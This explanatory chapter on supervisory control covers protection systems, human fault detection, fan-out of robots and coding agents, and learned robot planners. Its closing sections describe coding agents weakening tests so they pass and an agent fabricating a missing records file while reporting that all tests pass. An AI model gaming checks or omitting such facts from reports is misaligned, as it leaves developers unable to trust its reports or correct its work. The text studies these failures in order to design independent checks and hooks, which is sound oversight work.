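A protection system measures a dangerous quantity with its own sensor and shuts down the equipment if the quantity passes a limit. It keeps working when the controller has crashed, has received a bad set point or is relying on a faulty meter. In the earlier example, a meter that read 20 per cent low led the controller to raise the flow to 12.5. A protection system with a separate meter and a limit of 12 would stop the pump. It would not act if the first meter read only 10 per cent low, because the true flow would then be 11.1. It would also not detect the worn pump, whose flow stays at 10 or drops below it.

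A protection system's limit can also be based on the assumption that the machine is healthy. ATR had set the stall warning, which has its own sensors for the angle of the oncoming air, to act at a smaller angle than the one that would make the ailerons unstable. On Flight 4184 the ridge of ice lowered the angle of instability to about 5 degrees, and the ailerons moved before the warning could sound. The stall warning on Comair 3272 could not adjust for ice either. In both cases, the warning would have come too late even with a correct measurement of the angle.

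Protection systems are idle almost all the time, so their faults stay hidden until someone tests or needs the systems. If a system fails on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it once a year, it is out of action for an average of half a year after each failure, or about 4 per cent of the time. With a monthly test, the figure is about 0.4 per cent. But tests may interrupt production, and a technician may forget to reconnect something afterwards.

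False shutdowns are expensive, and they tempt operators to switch the protection off. Raising the limit that triggers a shutdown makes them rarer but delays the response to a real danger. A better method is to use three sensors and shut down when any two detect danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm at a given moment, and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of each error falls to about 0.03 per cent. Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, which is why the redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX does nothing when its two sensors disagree.

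### False reports from below

All of these checks assume that nobody has falsified the numbers they receive. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had infected the industrial controllers of a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw false readings that looked normal.

An upper computer cannot detect this if all its information comes through the infected one. Suppose the pump's controller always reports a command of 10 and a flow of 10, whatever the pump is doing. Both numbers are within range, the residual is 0, and the pump matches its healthy neighbours. More checks on the same two numbers would not help, because the infected controller supplies both.

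An accidental fault can also leave the screen looking normal, for example when a communication program crashes and keeps sending the last good values. This is easier to catch because the values stop showing the small variations that real measurements always have. An upper computer can also make small, unpredictable changes to the set point and check that the reported flow follows them. A recording of yesterday's readings would fail this test, but a malicious program that calculated how a healthy pump would respond could pass it.

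The stronger remedy is to send a measurement to the operator or to an independent protection system by a separate route. For the pump, this could be a meter on its electricity supply, with its own cable and display, since the power the pump draws depends on how hard it is really working. The maintenance equipment has to be separate too, because if engineers program the controller and the protection system from the same laptop, malware on it can compromise both.

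## The human supervisor as monitor of one machine or many

Automatic checks miss some faults, and designers usually rely on the human supervisor to notice them. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes failure detection, along with monitoring, as perhaps the supervisor's central task, because in normal operation the machine does the controlling. The supervisor therefore mostly scans the displays for values that have strayed too far from their set points. Psychologists have planted faults in simulated machines to measure how well people detect them.

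### Steering compared with watching

By the mid-1970s, experimenters disagreed about whether pilots detect faults better while flying by hand or while watching the autopilot fly. Laurence Young found in 1969 that people who watched someone else control a simulated system took two to five times as long to notice a change in it as people who controlled it themselves. But Arye Ephrath found in 1975 that people in simulated landings detected failures faster and missed fewer of them when an autopilot was in control.

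Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to answer this question with five student pilots. In some trials, each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a screen. In others, the student watched a simulated autopilot do it, with its delay adjusted so that it tracked about as accurately as that student. Normally the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed the system so that the stick mostly set the cursor's acceleration, and the cursor kept drifting after the stick returned to the centre. The student had six seconds to report each change by pulling a trigger.

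Students responded considerably faster when steering than when watching, but they caught fewer of the changes. Without a second task, the five students detected an average of about 48 per cent when steering and 69 per cent when watching. Wickens and Kessel describe the steering condition as only slightly less accurate because their measure also takes account of false alarms, which were a little rarer when students steered. With only five students and such a large gap in the raw detection rates, it is safer to conclude that students were faster when steering than that they were better at detecting changes.

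Students who were steering seem to have detected the change faster because of their hand movements. When the cursor became sluggish, they began to move the stick faster to compensate before they pulled the trigger. Their chance of detecting the change rose steeply for the first second or so and then more slowly, while for students who watched it rose at a steady rate. Wickens and Kessel conclude that the students who steered felt the change in their own movements, and that this information faded quickly.

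When an operator compensates for a fault, the error shown on the screen also shrinks. An operator who adapts well may therefore see a normal display and never notice the fault, a form of fault masking in which the controller is a person.

This account also explains most of the disagreement between Young and Ephrath. Young changed how the system responded to its controls, so his subjects had to move differently. Ephrath's failures were gradual drifts away from the flight path, which a person can correct without changing technique, so his subjects gained little information about them through their hands. Ephrath himself blamed the extra workload of steering, but according to the review *Lessons Lost*, he and Curry later concluded, in 1977, that the way people took part affected detection independently of workload. Wickens and Kessel also varied workload by giving the students a second tracking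 task. The second task made detection worse in both conditions and left the advantage of steering about the same.

### Practice at steering helps people watch

The five students had alternated between steering and watching, so they may have carried habits from one to the other. Kessel and Wickens repeated the experiment with separate groups in *The Internal Model*. Their method section lists 18 participants, though the abstract lists 16. Each group spent three days in its first condition and three in its second.

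The advantage of steering was about five times as large as before, and this time the steering group was more accurate as well as faster. The watching group did no better or worse than in the first experiment, so the whole increase came from the steering group. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students in the first experiment had learned to look for visual signs while watching, and kept relying on them when they could have used their hands.

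The groups then swapped tasks. People who had steered for three days were better at watching than people without that practice, and a control group that watched for all six days did not improve in the second half. Practice at watching helped people only slightly when they moved on to steering, and the benefit disappeared after a day.

Bainbridge had predicted this kind of trouble in her paper on the ironies of automation. She argued that operators who seldom control a process lose the skill to do so, although they need it most when the automation fails. She also expected the first generation of supervisors to rely on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would lack. The transfer result supports the idea that supervisors need practice at controlling. But it comes from students who practised for three days, so it cannot show how quickly a pilot loses the skill over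 years.

Bainbridge also predicted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Neither experiment tests this, since a fault occurred roughly every 30 seconds. A real autopilot may fail once in thousands of hours, and people who hardly expect a fault will probably be slower to recognise one than these students were.

### Constant reliability and complacency

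Supervisors usually have other work to do while they watch. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. The participants steered a circle to keep it on target and pumped fuel between tanks, both by hand. In the third task, a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. It missed some of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each missed one.

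For some people the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 per cent) or nine (56.25 per cent). For the others it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The groups began with similar detection rates. After the fourth block, people with the alternating computer caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that it missed, while people with the constant computer still had a low detection rate. In the last 20 minutes the computer stopped correcting gauges. People who had worked with the constant computer then improved, but not to the level of the others.

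The experimenters called this effect complacency, a word that suggests laziness, but their instructions partly explain it. They told everyone that the computer would handle the gauges, so they should concentrate on steering and fuel, but also asked them to catch whatever the computer missed. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups.

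A purely economic explanation does not fit well either. A malfunction that the computer missed lasted ten seconds, so a person had to look at the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes to be sure of seeing every one. Those 60 looks would find two malfunctions with the more reliable computer and seven with the less reliable one. If people checked only as often as the likely finds justified, those with the less reliable computer should have detected a larger share. Detection did not differ significantly between the two constant rates, though the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference.

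*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. They monitored less well when they had to divide their attention between the gauges and other tasks.

This affects the performance of the whole system as well as the person's. Suppose one supervisor has a computer that detects 14 of 16 malfunctions and catches a third of the two it misses, while another has a computer that detects nine and catches 80 per cent of the seven it misses. Both teams deal with about 14.6 of the 16 malfunctions, so the much better computer has not improved the overall result. It would be better to give supervisors faults to find in training, or to have them take over for a while, than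 to make automation unreliable on purpose. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained loss of performance when people resumed a task by hand after ten minutes of automation.

A supervisor may also rely on a machine because there is too little time to check it. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In automatic mode the system fired unless the operator vetoed its decision within about 15 seconds. The radar was known to show false targets, and 15 seconds was too short for even a sceptical operator to rule one out. The Army afterwards described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

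### The price of more automation

Engineers often describe how much a computer does by the stages it takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when the computer takes over more stages or has more autonomy within a stage. Christopher Wickens and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees. As the degree rose, performance improved when the automation worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that every experiment found the same steady improvement). Performance after the automation failed worsened, with a correlation of −0.34, and people knew less about the state of the system. The harm was most likely once the automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information.

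The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Fewer of the experiments measured performance after a failure than during normal operation, and the results of individual studies ranged from strong harm to none.

Researchers dispute whether the effect holds for professionals. A simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested nuclear plant operators with four degrees of automation, one of them fully manual, and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the fault in that study was a valve that failed to close, while the computer guiding the operators kept working. The study also measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a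 difference, and the operators' own ratings did show the trade-off.

The objection about the valve is the strongest, because a good assistant should help people deal with a broken valve. It also limits what designers can predict from the lumberjack effect. More automation may help when the plant fails and hurt when the assistant does, so a designer has to know how often each will fail. Wickens and colleagues concede that the evidence from complex settings "remains ambiguous". In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex systems from experiments like these.

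*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) studied simulated air traffic control in which a simple aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a more highly automated aid worked alongside it. It found that having both aids could help people when the more automated one failed and the highlighting still worked. If the highlighting failed too, people did worse, apparently because they had let it direct their attention.

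Independent replications are scarce in human factors research. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors* (2025) examined 550 studies that the field's leading journal published from 2020 to 2024. Only 8.6 per cent named replication as an aim, and about three quarters of those shared at least one author with the original study.

The commentary *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether these effects apply to generative AI, which can take over all four stages at once, because researchers have established the effects only with trained operators in bounded tasks. The tasks were bounded, but the commentary overstates the operators' training. Parasuraman's subjects had ten minutes of practice, and Wickens and colleagues regret how few of the 18 experiments used real operators.

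### Giving the supervisor something to feel

If feeling the controls helps a person steer, a machine might pass the same information to a person who is only monitoring. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot turned the control wheel further and further to the left, but the captain could not feel this because his hands were not on the wheel.

Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested the idea with ten people. An experimenter, playing the role of the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets and occasionally switched targets. The participant saw the cursor and all three targets, and had to keep reporting which one the experimenter was following. In one condition, a bar connected the experimenter's joystick to one under the participant's hand, so the participant felt every command. In another, the participant could see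 the joystick move, and in the last it did not move.

The joystick set the cursor's speed, so a command reveals where the cursor is about to go. If the controller commands a speed of K times the remaining distance, an observer who knows the command u and the cursor's position y can estimate the target:

target ≈ y + u/K

With K at 4.3 per second, the value used in the simulation, a command of 8.6 cm per second means the target is about 2 cm ahead of the cursor. In the simulation, estimating the target's position this way gave an error about 30 per cent smaller than using the cursor's position alone.

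| Condition | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick still | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Joystick visible and moving | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Joystick moving under the hand | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Only the difference in accuracy between feeling and seeing the joystick was statistically significant. Feeling it did not significantly improve accuracy over having no information about the command, which is the comparison a designer would care about most. Some participants said the visible joystick distracted them. The experiment also included no controller faults, so it measured how well people recognise what an automatic controller is trying to do, not how soon they notice it going wrong.

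In other designs the person keeps hold of the controls. *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining* (Wang, 2014), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, simulated a 16-tonne tracked vehicle on the seabed. Twelve male students drove it along a path with two joysticks, one for each track, while answering questions about a second display. Each student drove in three modes. Under manual control, the student did all the steering. Under haptic shared control, the joysticks also pushed towards the computer's settings, and the student could follow or resist. Under supervisory control, the computer steered until the student pulled a joystick back.

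While the path was clear, the vehicle stayed closer to it with more automation. It was typically 45 cm away under manual control, 35 cm with haptic guidance and 22 cm under supervisory control. At the end of the route, one track lost 20 per cent of its grip and the other 40 per cent, and no automatic system could recover. Wang compared only each student's first drive, because the students would expect the slip afterwards. That left four people per condition, all of whom had practised one slip during training. The vehicle strayed significantly further under supervisory than under manual control. Haptic guidance looked better than supervisory control, but the difference could have been due to chance.

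The thesis concludes that haptic guidance improves steering without the side effects of automation, but its results on obstacles are less favourable. The student drivers hit 26 per cent of the obstacles with guidance, 19 per cent under supervision and 15 per cent under manual control, although these differences were not significant. The design of the test is probably part of the reason. Each obstacle appeared seven seconds ahead of the vehicle, and the guidance encouraged a speed of 0.8 metres per second, so the driver had about 5.6 metres to steer around it, against 7 metres at full speed. The drivers also took longer to react to obstacles under supervision (1.55 seconds) than under manual control (1.27 seconds).

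Neither experiment shows that feeling an automatic controller's commands helps a supervisor find a fault, and a person can hold only one or two joysticks. The approach is therefore of little use to someone supervising a fleet.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed two measures for this question. Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it before it can run alone again. Suppose a robot runs for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Each robot takes 20 seconds of the person's time in every cycle of 140 seconds, so one person can serve 140/20 = 7 robots. In general:

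fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This is an upper limit. It assumes that each robot asks for help exactly when the person finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell, two of the three writers of the chapter that describes the Patriot, later added the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

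With 20 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the limit falls by 43 per cent, from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4. They counted the time a machine waits while the person works out what it needs, while the person is busy with another machine, and before the person notices that it needs help. In their simulation of unmanned aircraft, waiting cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The experiments on monitoring therefore bear on fan-out, since every late detection adds waiting time.

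The formula's limit of 4 is correct if the 20 seconds is time the person spends remembering what a robot was doing, because the person cannot help another robot meanwhile. If the robot is instead queuing while the person helps another one, the wait uses none of the person's time. One person could then serve seven robots or more, but each would be idle for longer. That is more likely to be acceptable for a robot vacuuming a floor than for one that is flying.

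The next table shows what happens when robots need help at random moments. It assumes that running times and interaction times are independent and exponentially distributed, with averages of 120 and 20 seconds.

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot works | Longest wait if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 s | 80% | 60 s |
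| 7 | 81% | 32 s | 70% | 120 s |
| 10 | 96% | 69 s | 57% | 180 s |

With seven robots, the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits 32 seconds on average, longer than the help takes.

Cummings and colleagues also report a limit, from a simulation in which operators directed 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every two minutes or every four. They note that performance in some air traffic studies also declined beyond about 16 aircraft. The similarity may be a coincidence, since fan-out depends on the task.

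### Robotaxis

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers. When its software can't reliably determine, for example, whether the car may pass a lorry blocking its lane, it can send a question and pictures to a remote assistant. At the American company Waymo, the assistant gives information or suggests a path, and the software continues to control the car.

Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors stopped funding in 2024, gave unusually detailed figures in late 2023. Its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 per cent, an assistant who was never idle could serve 33 cars. Cruise was therefore using about half of that capacity, which is consistent with the table and left slack for requests that arrived together.

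Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though the number of cars on the road per assistant is lower because some are always parked or charging. For a fan-out of 43, each car has to run unattended for 42 times as long as an interaction takes, which is 21 minutes if an interaction takes 30 seconds.

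These ratios measure how many requests for help the assistants can answer, because the assistants wait for a car to send one. The ratios do not mean that one person can watch 43 cars for faults. A car that misinterprets its surroundings without registering uncertainty sends no request, so the mistake has to be detected some other way.

### Several coding agents at once

Software developers now face the same question of how many machines one person can supervise. A coding agent, a program built on a language model, writes, runs and corrects code by itself for a while before a developer looks at the result. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he kept about five sessions running in his terminal and another five to ten in a web browser.

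If fifteen agents each need five minutes of attention at a time, each has to work alone for 70 minutes between visits to keep all of them busy. If they finish sooner, some will sit idle until the developer gets to them. The idle time does little harm, because a paused program does not crash into anything. An expert's account of his own habits shows that a person can start this many agents, but not how carefully he can check their work. Careful measurements are scarce, partly because it is hard to say how long a developer spent on one task when several were running.

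More capable agents do not automatically raise the fan-out. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and the developer needs 10 minutes to review the result, which gives a fan-out of 4. A better agent might work for two hours and produce four times as much code. If the review then takes 40 minutes, the fan-out is 120/40 + 1, which is still 4. Fan-out rises only if the review becomes quicker for the same amount of work, for example because automatic tests do part of it or because the developer reads less of the code. A developer who reads less also detects fewer faults, as did the people who watched a steady computer while attending to their other tasks.

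The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to recall what an agent was doing. If that takes five minutes, the 10-minute review becomes 15 minutes and the fan-out in the first example falls from 4 to 3.

### When the machines fail together

Fan-out depends on averages, and the average can stay almost the same while the worst case becomes much more likely. Suppose each of five agents has a 5 per cent chance of misreading an instruction. The expected number of mistakes is 0.25 whether or not the agents err independently. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in three million. If they all run the same model and the instruction is ambiguous, they may err together, and that chance could be as high as one in 20.

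A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but some sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe. The requests came in a burst, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

If 43 cars stop at once and one assistant needs 20 seconds for each, the last car waits 14 minutes. An event like this once a year barely changes a car's average neglect time, so a staffing plan based on that average would not prepare for it. Adding a few assistants would not be enough either, because answering all 43 cars within a minute would take 15 people instead of one.

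Designers can instead reduce the number of questions. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shifts a decision from the assistants to the cars, where no queue can form, and more then depends on how well the cars decide at those junctions.

Shared faults that raise no questions are harder to deal with. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported a series of these violations, recorded by cameras on its own buses. Comparing Waymo's cars with one another would have shown nothing unusual because they all ran the same software, as with the identical pumps that share a bad batch of bearings.

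## Learned models as planners and controllers

Robotaxis and coding agents both rely on trained models. To make one, engineers choose the general form of a program, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. An engineer can calculate from a cruise control's single rule how the car will climb a hill, but nobody can read such a rule out of billions of weights. Engineers have to test a trained model to find out what it does, and the tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

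### Planner, policy and body controller

A robot that tidies a kitchen has to interpret instructions such as "put the bowls away" and recognise bowls it has never seen. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, can do both, but they are large and therefore slow. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response times for models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. OpenVLA, with 7 billion weights, takes 166 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion, takes between 330 milliseconds and a second on a cluster of processors. By the formula for a 60-degree phase margin, a loop with no other delay could work at about 3 radians per second with OpenVLA and 0.5 to 1.6 with RT-2, compared with 7 for the human grip reflex.

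Robot designers have responded with a cascade. A large planner interprets the scene and the instruction. A smaller network, called the policy, combines the planner's output with fresh sensor readings to produce movements. Below it, a body controller drives the motors towards the positions the policy specifies. This lowest layer has traditionally been analytic, meaning that it calculates motor commands from equations for the robot's geometry and mechanics.

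*Helix*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes one such cascade. The planner has 7 billion weights and runs at 7 to 9 Hz. The policy has 80 million weights and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head at 200 Hz. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the planner runs at 10 Hz and the policy produces movements at 120 Hz. In both systems, the ratio between the policy's rate and the planner's exceeds the factor of 4 to 10 that control engineers recommend between nested loops.

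These output rates overstate how quickly the robots react. Yu and colleagues report a response time of 63.9 milliseconds for GR00T N1, but at 120 Hz a new movement is due every 8.3 milliseconds. The model therefore has to compute at least eight movements at once, in a batch called an action chunk. The camera image used for a chunk is older by the time the robot makes the later movements, so the robot works partly open loop between chunks.

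In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the body controller is also a trained network. It runs 1,000 times a second, keeps the whole robot balanced and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion. In the main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. This shows that the robot can do the task, but the announcement gives no success rate.

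General-purpose models can now also control robots without a trained policy. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without task-specific training, succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts on 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best trained policy in the comparison. The language model still does not run the fastest loop. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework from the group Grid Robotics, a local controller has to keep the robot stable even when a planner sends targets straight to the body.

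### What the planner sends down

The set point of a flow controller is a number with a unit, and it has the same meaning in both layers. Trained planners use other kinds of commands.

Some planners send commands in words. In Hi Robot and Gemini Robotics, a vision-language model interprets the user's request and passes the next subtask to an action model. A person can read these commands in a log or type a replacement. But a command like "pick up the cup" doesn't specify where to grip it, so the policy has to decide. An image can supply more detail. Qin and colleagues describe a system that generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step, which its policy then works towards.

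A planner can also mark a point in the camera image. Suppose the camera's focal length is 600 pixels and the planner marks an object 60 pixels to the right of the centre. If the object is 1 metre away, it lies 60/600 × 1 metre, or 10 cm, to the right. The robot needs both the point and the distance to calculate this. If its head then turns by 5 degrees, the same pixel corresponds to a place about 9 cm from the object, and a policy that uses the old point with the new image will miss.

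Helix's planner sends a single vector, a list of numbers whose meanings no engineer defined. Training used the policy's errors to adjust the weights of both networks, so the code developed jointly in the two. The vector can carry information that is hard to put into words, but a supervisor cannot read it, and an interlock cannot check it as it could check an altitude. Figure says its engineers benefit from being able to work on each network separately, but this independence is limited because a new planner would have to reproduce the old code, or Figure would have to retrain the policy.

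TypeGo, the planning software for a four-legged robot, lets its language models choose only from functions that developers have written and tested, such as moving forward or taking a picture. Most of these functions have to stop within a fixed time when another layer interrupts them. A separate program rejects a command to move if another task is already using the legs. Chen and colleagues designed TypeGo this way because they assume that any of the planning layers can be wrong.

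### When the plan is out of date

A policy that runs faster than its planner has to reuse old plans. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor, measures the effect of this reuse. In this system, a vision-language model processes the instruction and a camera image, and the policy reuses the stored result while a small, fast network supplies new images. The tests varied how often the planner refreshed its result, with 500 attempts per condition on a set of ten simulated tasks.

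| How they trained the policy | Refresh every 0.2 s | Every 1 s | Every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On up-to-date plans only | 97.5% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| Also on old plans | Not tested | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Also with the plan's age as an input | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| Also with part of the old image blanked out | Not tested | 95.9% | 95.5% |

At a two-second refresh, the plan was only about 0.75 seconds old on average, yet the policy trained on up-to-date plans failed in nearly four attempts out of ten. An engineered flow controller can safely hold an old set point for two seconds if the target is still right, but this policy had never been trained on plans that disagreed with its current images. Most of the gain came from adding old plans to the training data. Each of the two later improvements could be due to chance, though together they are probably real.

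Figure used a related method for Helix. During training, it gave the planner and the policy inputs from slightly different moments, with a gap that matched the delay between them on the real robot. Engineers can calculate how much delay a loop in a conventional cascade can tolerate, but with trained layers they have to include the delay in the training examples. A delay outside the range in those examples may cause failures that no calculation predicted.

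Yang and colleagues also found that a faster loop can do worse. Their policy normally computed a chunk of 20 movements, used ten and then computed a new chunk, a cycle of half a second. When it computed a new chunk for every movement, success at the two-second refresh fell from 61.4 to 26.9 per cent without training on old plans, and from 95.5 to 91.4 per cent with it. Successive chunks were predicted separately and were inconsistent; one might bring the hand to a bowl from the left and the next from the right. Pulling each new chunk towards the unused part of the last one raised success to 97.1 per cent with that training, but only to 39.2 per cent without it.

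Their policy also went on handling the objects in front of it when the instruction did not fit the scene. A flow controller with an impossible set point leaves a lasting error that an alarm can detect, but this policy's movements looked normal while it did the wrong task. Yang and colleagues trained the planner to judge whether the instruction matched the scene and to stop the arm if it did not. This worked without lowering the success rate on instructions that did fit.

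### Planning a drive on Mars

The planners in these robots run several times a second, or every few seconds, so nobody can check each plan before the robot acts on it. Mars rover drivers have time to check because they send each route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that a language model had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, reports in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that its engineers gave Anthropic's model Claude orbital images and terrain slope data. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments,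 criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with photographs from the ground, which the model had not received. The photographs showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Between waypoints, its onboard navigation system steered it around obstacles.

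In Sheridan's terms, the model acted as the advising part of a human-interactive computer, because its route had no effect until the engineers sent it. The onboard navigation was the task-interactive computer. The check worked partly because a simulator could run the plan and a driver could read it, which would not be true of Helix's vector. But the correction came from extra information about the ground. A simulation built on the same orbital images as the plan could have missed the same things.

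In its summary, JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the draft but not the final version. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve planning time. Two successful drives make the method credible, but neither account compares the routes with those human drivers would have chosen for the same ground.

### Coding agents and the five duties of a supervisor

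A coding agent closes a control loop when it changes a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. The tests act as the sensor, the failures are the error, and the set point is for all tests to pass. This part of the agent's work corresponds closely to that of a task-interactive computer, but other parts do not.

| Work in a coding task | Closest part of Sheridan's arrangement | Reason |
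|---|---|---|
| Running tests after an edit and fixing what fails | Task-interactive computer | A measurement of the result determines the next action |
| Retrying a command that failed | Task-interactive computer | The response depends on whether the command worked |
| Turning a request into a list of changes | Human-interactive computer | It interprets an instruction and sets subgoals |
| Deciding what counts as finished | Human supervisor | It sets the target for the loop |
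| Judging whether the code is clear | Human supervisor | No test measures it |

One agent often does the work in the first three rows, so a single program contains both of Sheridan's computers. The agent can also do work in the fourth row. For example, if it has permission to edit the tests, it can make them pass by weakening them, whereas a flow controller cannot change its own set point.

Code can also pass its tests without doing what the user wants. Suppose a shop wants a 10 per cent discount on orders over £100, and the tests use orders of £50 and £200. Code that also discounts an order of exactly £100 would pass both tests. Like any inner loop, the agent corrects only the errors that its sensor, in this case the tests, can detect.

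Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how developers supervise this work. They watched 19 experienced developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers used the diagrams, recordings and spoken comments to rearrange Sheridan's five duties into seven stages.

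| Sheridan's duty | Stages with coding agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The written plan is also the agent's first instruction |
| Teach (instruct the computer) | Plan, Teach | Separate teaching remains only for corrections |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers often leave the agent alone, then inspect the finished work |
| Intervene | Teach, Manual Fix | They send new instructions or edit the code themselves |
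| Learn | Update Assets | They record lessons in files that later agents will read |

Neglect time in the fan-out formula measures waiting. Some participants started another agent while they waited, and others watched videos. Review matters more here than in Sheridan's scheme, which treats inspection of the result as part of monitoring. One participant explained that a plan cannot capture everything he intends, so the agent guesses the rest, and he sees the guesses only when he reviews the result.

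Park and colleagues also analysed a sample of 30 Reddit threads and marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. People may write more about the stages that annoy them, so the counts do not measure how developers spend their time. The diagrams have a weakness too, because the researchers explained Sheridan's five stages to the participants before the participants drew anything. The study described what developers do but did not test which habits produce better software.

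Many of the developers on Reddit handed part of the supervision back to machines. Some had one agent review another's code and return it until the reviewer found no more problems. Some chose a reviewing model from a different company, since two models of the same kind may miss the same mistakes. Others used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and returned any failure before the agent could build on the mistake.

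A written instruction to run the tests would be less dependable than a hook, because an agent may give the instruction less weight as its working text grows longer. As one developer put it, "a hook is code; it fires every time". Hooks and tests keep an engineered check below the trained model, much as an interlock does for an autopilot.

### Reports that a model writes

The reports in a process plant come from sensors and fixed programs. They can be wrong, but an engineer can trace how the computer produced them. A trained model's report comes from the same weights that produced the action. Helix's policy, for example, outputs a percentage of task completion along with its targets for the fingers. The robot uses this predicted percentage to decide when to stop, but a screen could display it like a measurement.

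*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a robot fetching a blue cup. The grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. After each command, the planner should therefore check whether the lower layer accepted it, whether the movement ended, whether the physical effect occurred, and whether the result is what the user wanted. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island could not provide the third check, because it did not show whether the valve had actually closed.

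A coding agent can hide a fault by compensating for it, as a controller can hide a worn pump. Suppose an agent cannot find a file of customer records, makes one up so that the program will run, and reports that all tests pass. The report is accurate, but it omits the fact that the records are made up, which the developer needs to know. To catch this, the developer needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as an automatic log of the files it created.

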